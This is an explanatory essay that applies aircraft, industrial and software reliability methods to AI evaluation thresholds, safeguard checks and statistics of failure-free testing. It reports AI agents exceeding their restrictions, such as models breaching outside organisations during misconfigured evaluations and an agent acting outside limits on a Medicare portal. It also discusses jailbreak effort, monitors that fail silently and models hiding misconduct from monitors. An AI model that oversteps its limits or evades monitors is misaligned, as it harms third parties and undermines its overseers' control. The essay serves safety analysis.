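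Despite these findings, Parker and colleagues knew of no failure that anyone had traced to the table. NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) quotes William Prosser, who led the work, as saying that "the sky is not falling". The data are fifty years old, and some methods, especially ultrasound, have since improved. NASA's rules also never formally required 95% of inspectors to reach the standard. The other margins probably help prevent failures too. A designer who assumes a crack in the worst possible place and requires the part to last four lifetimes can be somewhat wrong about the crack's size.

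NASA has since tightened its method. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) sets out a requirement for at least ten inspectors, and for a flaw size at which 90% of inspectors achieve the usual 90% detection with 95% confidence. It also recommends a limit on false alarms. Parker and colleagues intended the requirement for NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023), the current version of the standard.

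AI evaluation is a much younger field than crack inspection, but its thresholds could have a similar history. A pass mark that one team chooses for a single model could easily end up in other companies' frameworks, and later in law, after everyone has forgotten where it came from. NASA's experts could go back to Bishop's original hits and misses, but nobody can check an AI evaluation that way if the evaluators publish only a score.

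### Thresholds measured by effort

Unlike a crack in a wing, a security weakness does harm when someone deliberately exploits it, so security engineers describe it by how much effort an attacker needs to do so. The best-developed scheme is that of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under this standard, a product has to withstand attackers up to a stated "attack potential".

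Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points. The official evaluation methodology, in its 2022 edition, gives these scores:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
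| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The easiest attack that works determines the product's level:

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Product withstands attackers up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No level |
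| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

In an invented example, an evaluator finds a way to open an electronic office door lock. The attack would take six weeks to develop (7 points) and needs someone with ordinary professional skill (3) but no secret information (0). The attacker must have the lock for a few weeks, which counts as moderate opportunity (4), and can use shop-bought tools (0). The total is 14, so the attack needs Moderate potential.

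The lock can still be certified, even though the evaluator knows how to open it, if the manufacturer has claimed only that it withstands Enhanced-Basic attackers. The evaluator reports the weakness, which the methodology calls a residual vulnerability. If the manufacturer has claimed resistance to Moderate attackers, the same weakness makes the lock fail. The certificate covers attacks up to a stated level of effort, much as a crack inspection covers cracks above a stated size.

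The score can also fall without any change to the lock. If the attacker publishes a program that does all the difficult work, anyone with a laptop can open the lock in an afternoon, and the score drops from 14 to about 1. By contrast, finding a crack in a wing doesn't make the next one easier to find or more dangerous.

### What counts as size in an AI system

The detection curve works only if a defect has a size. The Department of Defense requires a size that engineers can define and measure unambiguously, and defects of the same size must produce similar responses from the instrument. Corrosion often fails to meet these requirements, since a patch of rust may have no single dimension that predicts whether an instrument will detect it. Many defects in AI systems resemble corrosion more than cracks. At least three measures could serve as their size, but each works only for some defects.

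Severity is the most obvious measure of an AI defect's size, but it is a poor guide to whether evaluators will find the defect. Larger cracks are more dangerous and, with rare exceptions, easier to find, so engineers can use crack size to judge both how much a crack matters and how likely they are to catch it. In AI, a chatbot that constantly gets shop opening hours wrong has a nearly harmless defect that is easy to find, while a model that helps with a nerve agent only when someone splits the request into twenty innocent chemistry questions has a terrible defect that is hard to find. Severity should still determine how hard evaluators look.

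Measuring a defect by its rarity gives a detection curve much more like the one for cracks. Suppose evaluators draw 1,000 test requests at random from ordinary use. They will almost certainly see a behaviour that occurs once in 100 requests, but they have only about a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 100,000. At ten million requests a day, the rarer behaviour would still appear about 100 times daily. Rarity is a useful measure for faults that nobody is trying to cause, such as false medical advice, but not for attacks, because attackers don't send requests at random. Someone who knows a secret phrase that unlocks harmful behaviour could use it successfully every time, even though random testing might never find it.

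For deliberate misuse, the effort an attack takes is the better measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's testers tried to find a universal jailbreak for each, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biology. It took them about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second.

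That is a large improvement, but a safeguard that seems strong for AI may still be weak by the standards of the Common Criteria. Seven hours of work scores 0 points for time, an expert attacker adds 6, and brief access with ordinary equipment adds 1. The total of 7 is below the 10 needed for Basic, the lowest level of resistance to attack. If the company blocked suspicious accounts, so that an attacker had to go through dozens of them, a higher score for opportunity might bring the total to 10. The comparison is rough because nobody designed these scores for chatbots, the institute's testers may have had information that outsiders lack, and more recent models may be harder to break.

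Effort can't be the measure for every defect either, because some, such as a model deleting a customer's files on its own initiative, involve no attacker. It seems best to measure misuse by the effort an attacker needs and faults in ordinary use by how often they occur, with stricter thresholds for more severe harms in both cases. Testers would then need to work harder than any likely attacker to check for a capability that could kill thousands of people, while a sample of ordinary conversations might be enough to check for occasional rudeness.

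Even with a sensible measure of size, evaluators can't yet copy the 29-crack test. Suppose a team wants to show it would find 90% of the models that could help the five criminals attack the water company, where an expert needs two weeks to draw out that help. The team would need 29 models known to have this defect at about that level of difficulty, along with some that don't have it, and would have to find the defect in all 29. Metalworkers can grow a crack to order and then break the specimen open to measure it. AI researchers can plant defects, and some have tested auditors this way, but it is far from clear that planted defects are as hard to find as natural ones.

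Pooling easier and harder cases would repeat Bishop's mistake. An evaluator who finds 28 blatant defects and one subtle one has shown very little about their ability to find subtle defects. In a related Department of Defense example, engineers combined results from four engine disks and got an average curve that described none of them. A single detection rate for "dangerous capabilities", averaged over hacking, biology and manipulation, could mislead in the same way.

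### Early-warning thresholds

Some AI developers already use a version of the inspection interval. They set an alarm below the capability level that worries them and test often enough that a model should trigger the alarm before it reaches that level.

Anthropic gave the clearest numbers in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that the margin would be larger than the fourfold gap between tests. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from further training and better tools. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

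The aircraft rule would have been stricter. A model just below the alarm at one test would get its next test at four times the compute, still short of the dangerous level at six times. The test after that would come at 16 times, well past the dangerous level, so the developer would have only one chance to notice the danger in time. Because growth here is multiplicative, placing tests halfway to the dangerous level would mean testing each time compute grew by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. The developer would then get a second test by the time the model reached the dangerous level.

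Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, sets no fixed ratio. The company's early-warning evaluations have an "alert threshold", meant to show when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. If rapid progress makes the margin seem inadequate, the company may test more often or move the threshold. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one kind of help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but that a revised version might within a few months.

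OpenAI's framework of April 2025 works more like a two-stage inspection. The company first runs automated tests that can cover many models cheaply, and a high enough score can lead to a closer study by experts. This arrangement depends on the accuracy of the automated tests, because experts may never study a model that wrongly scores too low. The European Code also requires a safety margin but, as the previous section explained, lets the developer decide how wide it should be.

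All these margins depend on a forecast of growth. Engineers can repeatedly measure how quickly a crack lengthens in a given alloy under a given load. There is no comparable law for AI capabilities. A finished model does not learn new skills on its own, but its apparent ability can increase suddenly when users find a better way to prompt it or connect it to a new tool. The next model's hacking ability may also improve by much more than people would expect from its training compute. Anthropic's factor of six was a reasonable precaution in 2023, but it was not based on the kind of evidence that supports an interval of 6,000 flights.

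The two margins also serve different purposes. An aircraft designer has to show that the part would survive with a crack that inspectors might have missed. An alert threshold gives a developer time to prepare, but does not show that anyone would be safe if the test had missed a dangerous model. To meet the aircraft designer's standard, a developer would have to assume that its model is somewhat more capable than any test has shown, and then demonstrate that its safeguards would still hold. If they would not, the developer could demand a more sensitive test, as the Shuttle's engineers demanded an inspection that could find smaller cracks when a part failed the four-lifetime calculation.

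## Failures that show themselves and failures that must be looked for

A crack in a wing keeps growing, so an inspector who misses it today may find it next time. Many other failures, such as a broken sensor in a fire alarm, stay hidden until the equipment is needed. Maintenance engineers therefore ask of each part whether anyone would notice if it stopped working. If nobody would, someone has to check it on a schedule. AI developers face the same question about the filters, monitors and sealed test environments around their models.

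### Evident and hidden failures

Nowlan and Heap (1978) drew this distinction in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, which describes a way of planning maintenance that they had developed at United Airlines. They call a function evident if the operating crew will notice its failure during their normal duties, and hidden if the crew will not.

The fire detector in an aircraft engine has a hidden function even though it works throughout the flight, because a failed detector is as silent as a working one when there is no fire. The extinguisher's function is also hidden, because nobody uses it until there is a fire.

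Crews on a fleet of Boeing 747s made 66% of the failure reports that arose away from the maintenance base in 1975, but crews cannot detect every failure. Nowlan and Heap explain that people can detect a failure only if they are in a position to observe it and have a standard for recognising it. A crew would recognise a loose turbine blade as a problem, but cannot see one from the cockpit. A crew that sees erratic instrument readings may shut down an engine and report that it failed, when the fault was in the instruments.

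A hidden failure does no direct harm, since the crew would notice if it did. It is dangerous because something else may fail later. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of two parts to work, and each part independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given flight. If both work at take-off, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If one has already failed without anyone noticing, the chance is 1 in 100.

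### How soon someone has to notice

People can disagree about what counts as "normal duties." An airline could make a hidden failure evident by adding a check to the crew's duties, without changing the aircraft.

Regulators and manufacturers had a similar argument over *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for large aircraft. In the rule, "latent failure" means roughly a hidden failure and has nothing to do with legal liability for a defect. The FAA first defined it as a failure that is not apparent to the flight crew or maintenance staff. Brazil's regulator objected that maintenance staff do find such failures through periodic checks. The FAA switched to the Brazilian wording, under which a failure is latent if, when it occurs, nobody detects it and no warning signals it.

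Boeing, Garmin and Canada's regulator, among others, wanted the definition of "latent failure" to cover only failures that stay latent for more than one flight. The FAA refused because a failure that nobody can detect is latent however long it lasts. But it did use the one-flight limit in the strictest part of the rule.

Suppose a standby pump fails on a morning flight, the aircraft flies again in the afternoon, and a mechanic finds the fault that evening. Under the FAA's definition, the failure was latent from the moment it happened, and it lasted longer than one flight. Under a rule that gave people until the next day to notice, it would be evident. Nowlan and Heap's test is whether the crew would have noticed the failure during their normal duties, so the mechanic's discovery wouldn't count. The choice of definition matters because maintenance planners schedule special checks for hidden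 failures and can leave many evident ones until somebody reports them.

### Why protective devices need checks

Most hidden failures are in protective devices. IMRBPB's *Identification of failure causes*, an issue paper from the international board that sets policy for aircraft maintenance reviews, asks analysts to take particular care with devices that alert the crew, shut down equipment after a failure, or relieve abnormal conditions. These devices do little or nothing in normal operation, so routine use gives little evidence of whether they work.

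*Failure Finding* (1998), an article in the trade magazine Efficient Plant, claims that hidden failures affect only protective devices. That is true only under a broad definition of protection. Nowlan and Heap describe an aircraft control with an inner and an outer shaft, either of which can do the job alone. If one breaks, the pilot feels no difference. Both shafts are ordinary working parts, but each also protects against the loss of the other.

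To find out whether a device works, someone has to make it do its job, which engineers call a failure-finding check. Replacing the device on a schedule or looking for signs of wear doesn't show whether it works. *Failure Finding* recommends testing the entire chain, for example by blowing smoke at a smoke detector and listening for the alarm. A check that only sounds the horn would miss a dead sensor.

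According to the same article, up to 40% of the ways a modern industrial system can fail are hidden. It also claims that many maintenance programmes covered fewer than a third of protective devices, that staff knew about another third but ignored them, and that often nobody knew the rest existed. The article gives no data for these figures, and they are old, but people could easily forget a device that never did anything.

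### How often to check

Suppose a device works at one check and fails at some random moment before the next. On average the failure will come halfway through the interval, so the device will be out of action for half the time between checks. If the checks are T years apart and the device fails on average once every M years, the share of time it is out of action is about

T / (2M)

A device that fails once every ten years and is checked once a year will be out of action about 1/20 of the time, or 5%. If the device is needed in an emergency once every five years, there will be 20 emergencies in a century, and it will be out of action for about one of them. A company with 100 such devices should therefore expect about one unprotected emergency a year.

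For a single device, monthly checks would reduce unprotected emergencies from about one a century to about one in 1,200 years. If nobody checked the device, a failure would last until the next emergency exposed it. If emergencies arrived at random and the device were repaired after each one that exposed a failure, it would be out of action a third of the time, and nearly seven emergencies a century would be unprotected.

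The formula is an approximation that works best when T is much shorter than M. In Nowlan and Heap's example, mechanics check a device every 500 hours, and it fails on average every 2,000 hours. They calculate that it has a 78% chance of surviving from one check to the next, and average this with the 100% at the start to get 89% availability. The device is out of action 11% of the time by this method, compared with 12.5% using T/(2M).

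The availability a device needs depends on what happens without it. Nowlan and Heap report that engineers often aim for 95% when safety is not at stake, which the yearly check above would just achieve. Airlines test an engine's fire-warning system before every flight.

### Undetected failures in industrial and car safety

Several certification standards quantify this reasoning. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, separates dangerous failures that a system's own diagnostics detect from those they miss. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the chance of an undetected failure keeps rising until someone finds and repairs it. The industry calls a failure-finding check a "proof test".

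For a single device, HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* takes a formula from the standard that multiplies the dangerous failure rate by the test interval and divides by two. This is the same as T/(2M), because the failure rate is 1/M. The result determines which of four safety integrity levels (SILs) the device can reach. Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, sets out the bands for devices that are rarely needed:

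| Level | Average chance that the device fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The device that is checked yearly and has a 5% chance of failing when needed falls in SIL 1. To get that chance below 1%, the owner would have to test the device more than once every ten weeks. Frequent testing alone would not qualify it for SIL 2, because the standard has other requirements.

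Adding a second device helps less than it would if the two always failed independently, because a power cut or a bad batch of parts can disable both at once. If two of these devices did fail independently and had their yearly checks together, both would be out of action about 0.3% of the time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives formulas that include a term for failures with a common cause. If 10% of failures have a common cause, the figure rises to about 0.8%, most of it from those failures.

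ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, instead uses a latent-fault metric, which Texas Instruments defines as the percentage of latent faults that are detected or prevented. Latent faults do no harm alone but could do harm together with another fault. The targets are 60%, 80% and 90% for the three highest of the standard's four safety levels. Suppose a braking circuit has 1,000 such faults per billion hours, and 80 of them could go unnoticed. It would score 92%, meeting the highest target. The score alone doesn't show how long those 80 faults would stay hidden.

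### The FAA's limits on latent failures

Before 2024, FAA regulations allowed an aircraft to be certified even if a latent failure could combine with one other failure to cause a disaster. They also did not require inspections for such failures, although manufacturers already specified these inspections as industry practice. An advisory group had recommended consistent rules in 2010, and Europe adopted them in 2020.

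The new rule requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise to minimise how long they last. The rule is stricter where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that further fault tolerance is impractical, and that the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. If one latent failure has already happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe must also be "remote".

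The rule defines "remote" in words, but *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia entry on the FAA's guidance, gives the usual figure as less than 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The overall chance of a catastrophic failure must be less than 1 in 1 billion per flight hour.

Suppose a backup valve fails without any sign once in a million flight hours. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 just before each check, which is the limit. If the main valve fails at the "remote" limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the chance of losing both valves is 1 in 100 million per hour. That is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure, so the manufacturer would still have to improve one of the valves or check the backup more often.

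The separate limits prevent a manufacturer from relying entirely on one very good part. If the main valve failed only once in 100 million hours, the system could meet the overall target even with a backup that was broken on one flight in ten. But on those flights, a failure of the main valve alone would cause a disaster.

The FAA also requires manufacturers to establish the maintenance checks needed to prevent these combinations, and to list those checks among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. Airbus suggested that such checks "detect" failures and do not "prevent" them. The FAA kept "prevent" because finding the latent failure in time prevents the catastrophe. The aircraft's safety case therefore depends partly on mechanics continuing to carry out the checks.

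### Hidden failures around an AI model

When a chatbot gives someone the wrong opening hours for a shop, the failure becomes evident when the person arrives at a locked door. Under Nowlan and Heap's two conditions, however, a wrong answer is not always evident to the person who reads it. A patient who gets a wrong drug dose from a chatbot can see the answer but may have no standard for recognising the mistake.

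The safeguards around a model can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer uses a second model to monitor an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and to alert staff if the agent does something forbidden. After a software update, the monitor starts receiving empty records. It raises no alerts, which looks to the staff as if the agent is behaving perfectly. A shutdown command that nobody ever uses could also be broken for months before anyone finds out.

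Isolated test environments can fail in the same way. The evaluators in the water company example built 40 simulated networks. If someone accidentally left one connected to the real internet, the model might attack a real company while the evaluators kept recording scores that looked normal.

Developers could adopt the failure-finding check with little change. To test the monitor, they could have an agent take a harmless action that should set off an alert, and see whether the alert reaches the person on duty. To test an enclosure, they could try to contact one of their own computers outside it. An automatic signal that the monitor is still running would also help, but the monitor with the empty records would have kept sending it.

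### Three delays in 2026

Several AI safeguards failed in 2026 without the public, and in at least one case the developer, knowing for months.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April, between three and four months before. A failure in a May test of Google's Gemini took about four months to become public and was confirmed in September. In June, an OpenAI agent acted outside its restrictions on a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of it about two months later, in August.

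OpenAI's delay is the time until the company knew of the failure, which is the delay that matters for T/(2M). The other two delays end at public disclosure or confirmation, and the companies may have known earlier. A slow investigation or a reluctance to publish could delay disclosure, and more frequent checks wouldn't fix either problem.

OpenAI's two-month delay can still give a sense of scale. If a company found failures only through regular checks, an average delay of two months would mean that it checked every four months. That is a very long time between checks of a restriction on an agent that can act at any hour. But OpenAI's delay comes from one incident, so it isn't an average, and nothing here shows that a scheduled check found the failure.

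A failure can also be hidden from the developer but evident to someone else. Staff at a breached organisation may see an intruder in their records long before the developer knows its model was responsible. They would need a quick way to find out whose model it was and whom to call.

### Where the formula fails for AI

The formula T/(2M) assumes that the device worked at the start of the interval. That is reasonable for a valve that someone has just tested, but a misconfigured enclosure may never have worked. It would then not work at any point in the interval, and its average time between failures would be irrelevant. Catching such failures requires a check before each test run and after each change to the software, much as airlines test the fire warning before each flight. This is probably the easiest improvement to make, since a computer can do most of the checking.

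The formula also assumes that the device is rarely needed. According to the Health and Safety Executive, it applies only if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the proof tests. Abrahamsen (2010) gives the example of a rarely needed device as a safety valve in an undersea oil well, which normally stays open. NTNU and SINTEF, two Norwegian research organisations, describe separate categories for safety functions that are needed more often and for those that work continuously. A filter on a popular chatbot belongs in one of these categories, because people may send it forbidden requests every minute.

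Yearly checks protect much less when demands are frequent. The device that fails once in ten years would fail about ten times in a century, and with yearly checks each failure would last six months on average. If an emergency came every five years, the device would usually be working again before anyone needed it, and only about one emergency in the century would go unprotected. If a forbidden request came every minute, all ten failures would let something through, and the checks would come too late to prevent the first harm.

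Attackers look for broken safeguards and may tell others when they find one, so, unlike a factory alarm, an AI safeguard is needed more often once it has broken. An agent that tries many routes to finish its task could have a similar effect without intending harm, because it will keep using whichever route is open.

Even a good test can miss failures. The standard's formula assumes that a proof test reveals every undetected failure. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption too optimistic for many uses, because a realistic test may be impractical or dangerous. Suppose the yearly test of our device can find only 80% of its failures, and the rest remain until the owner replaces the device after ten years. If no emergency exposes them earlier, the device will be out of action about 13% of the time instead of 5%.

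The coverage of a test may be much harder to estimate for an AI filter. Developers can resend last year's attacks and confirm that the filter blocks them, but this shows little about whether it would block an attack invented last week. The filter may also get worse gradually, from catching 95% of forbidden requests to catching 70%, and it would probably still catch a single test request. To detect this decline, developers would need to send a varied set of requests and track the share that gets through. If the safeguard watches for misconduct by a model that hides it, a planted example may be easier to catch than real misconduct.

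Common-cause failures are likely to be a worse problem too. Two filters trained on the same examples may both miss the same disguised request, and a monitor built from the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. Developers who multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent could badly overstate their protection. Copies of a filter also fail together, so one new attack can defeat it for every customer on the same day.

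### What current AI rules require

Some AI standards and laws call for regular reviews that could cover safeguards. The US AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, calls for organisations to assess regularly whether their existing controls are effective, but it is voluntary and sets no interval. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits of the management system at planned intervals that the organisation chooses. The European Code's yearly self-assessment could also cover safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their published frameworks annually.

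The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 come closest to an outside check. An auditor could reasonably ask for proof that a monitor still raises alerts, but might also accept a document describing how it is meant to work.

None of these appears to require a functional check like the FAA's for a backup valve, which is scheduled according to how often the part fails and how bad the consequences would be. A yearly review suits a device that fails once in ten years. If software updates broke an AI filter once a year on average, and nobody noticed between reviews, the filter would be broken more than a third of the time. To set a better interval, developers would need to record how often their safeguards fail and how long each failure lasts, including failures that did no harm.

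## What a run of tests without a failure shows

When a safeguard passes every scheduled check, or a model answers thousands of test questions without doing anything wrong, evaluators can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. The result is often higher than people expect, and it depends on assumptions that AI tests often violate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of all uses, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence, evaluators look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

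(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 29-crack test uses the same calculation. If an inspector finds all 29 cracks, we can be 95% confident that the inspector's miss rate is below about 3/29, or 10%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies both versions to industrial software. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, an engineer needs 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%.

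For an AI model, 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1%. If people use the model ten million times a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The model may fail far less often than this, or never, but 3,000 trials can't show it. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, evaluators would need 30 million clean trials, as many as three days of real use.

A single failure raises the limit only modestly, from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Fixing the failure can raise it much more. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the cautious course for safety-critical software is to treat a repaired program as a new one, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault. If a model fails on trial 2,000, and the developer retrains it and runs another 1,000 trials without a failure, then by Littlewood's argument only the last 1,000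 count and the limit is 0.3%. The argument seems at least as strong for AI, since retraining can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the original failure.

### A billion hours without a failure

Under this rule, very low failure rates take too long to demonstrate by testing. Aviation's limit of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

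In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a target ten times stricter: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure:

| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
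| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. AI developers can run many more copies of a model, but someone has to judge every answer, and judging an answer may take longer than producing it.

Butler and Finelli found a partial exception for slow systems. If a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait would fall to 1.3 years. They warned that slow systems usually take much longer than that to process each input, so the real saving would be smaller.

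Extrapolating from progress in removing bugs does not necessarily save developers time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The later bugs take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. In nine large IBM products, about a third of the known faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses these figures to show why counting bugs is a poor way to measure reliability. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents ten times as many. Likewise, an AI developer's count of 100 fixed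 jailbreaks is a poor measure of reliability unless someone knows how often people would have used them.

Littlewood also describes a result that he and Strigini published in 1993. After a system has run for some period without a failure, that evidence alone supports only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another period as long. A simple version of the argument treats all failure rates as equally likely before the test. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

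t / (t + s)

After a system has run for some time without a failure, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without one is one half. To be 99% sure that the next 1,000 hours will be free of failures, testers would need 99,000 hours without one. The same calculation works for separate trials. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the chance of getting through a day of ten million uses without one is about 3 in 10,000. Someone with other good reasons to trust the system could start from a more favourable assumption and claim greater reliability, so the quality of those reasons matters a great deal.

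### What engineers rely on instead

Aircraft fly safely with software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. Engineers justify trusting it partly by how they developed it. DO-178B, the 1992 guidance on airborne software, concluded that the available methods could not estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. It therefore recommends development and checking procedures instead of setting a numerical target for that probability. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient. Even a long record of success with one process would show only how reliable its products are on average.

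For a small enough program, engineers can try to prove that the code meets its specification. But the proof may contain a mistake, and the specification may leave out something the engineers wanted.

A third approach is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same control program separately, and a voting device follows the majority. If each program runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong majority in an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and Littlewood adds that some inputs are harder than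 others, so even teams that work separately will tend to fail on the same ones.

Engineers can also claim a lower level of reliability. The designers of the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor originally needed to show that it would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. After reviewing the development process, extensive tests and an automated analysis of the code, experts concluded that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000. A re-examination of the plant's wider safety case showed that this was good enough, partly because the rest of the plant could tolerate the higher failure rate.

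Sizewell's software also has a much simpler hard-wired backup, and Littlewood shows how such a backup can support a stronger claim. Suppose the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains any fault. Littlewood makes the worst-case assumption that a faulty backup fails every time the complex system does. If the existence of a fault in the backup is independent of failures in the complex system, the chance that both fail on a given demand is one in a million. This independence is easier to defend than independence between two complicated programs.

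AI developers could use a similar arrangement for some harms. Nobody can prove that a model will never try to make a fraudulent payment, but a developer could put a small program between the model and the bank to refuse any transfer above £100. Engineers have a realistic chance of proving that program correct. The arrangement would not work for bad medical advice, because no program that simple can recognise it.

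### Where testing can support a number

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers shouldn't give up on measuring software reliability, because even a rough figure can improve decisions. In a simplified version of his example, a machine fails if a part with a failure rate of one in 100,000 breaks, or if the software and its mechanical backup, which fails once in 100 times, both fail. Engineers who assume that the software is practically perfect will spend their money improving the part. If they can justify only a one-in-100 failure rate for the software, the software and backup will both fail once in 10,000 times, so improving them should come first.

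Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also showed that some useful claims can be tested. To support a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence, engineers need 4.6 million tests without a failure, which a computer can often run easily. His team tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine running at that speed could try them all in less than a day.

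He doesn't claim that this works for all software, and he thinks millions of hours of testing is barely plausible for programs that run continuously. His argument is compatible with Butler and Finelli's, because a failure rate of one in a million demands is often testable even though one in ten billion hours is not. Exhaustive testing of a chatbot is impossible, but several million short trials may well be affordable. It is harder to determine whether the rule of three applies to those trials.

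### Three thousand trials or thirty questions

The rule assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose evaluators write 30 questions and ask each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the question, the 3,000 trials tell them little more than 30 would. The upper limit on the failure rate across all questions of that kind would be about 10%, not the 0.1% they might report. Many slightly reworded copies of a question could cause the same problem. Zhao names other sources of dependence, such as earlier turns in a conversation and the shared state of the service.

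Asking each question only once can also miss failures, because a model's answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, choosing the most likely next word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Evaluators need many different questions to learn about the whole range of uses, and many answers to each question to learn about rare failures.

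In February 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of this problem. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the guide, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on the wider class of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time evaluators ask. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 74% to 85%, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

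NIST illustrated its methods with results from 22 advanced models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The uncertainty ranges were wider for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider class of similar questions, than for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Two models could therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider class, and a buyer who picks the higher scorer may be choosing a model that was only lucky in which questions the benchmark included.

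The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in an accuracy score is to divide the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this gives a range that is valid for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty together with each AI model's ability. This method gave narrower ranges for generalized accuracy but needed more assumptions.

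They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on the table task than on the fallacy task when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

### Tests drawn from the conditions of use

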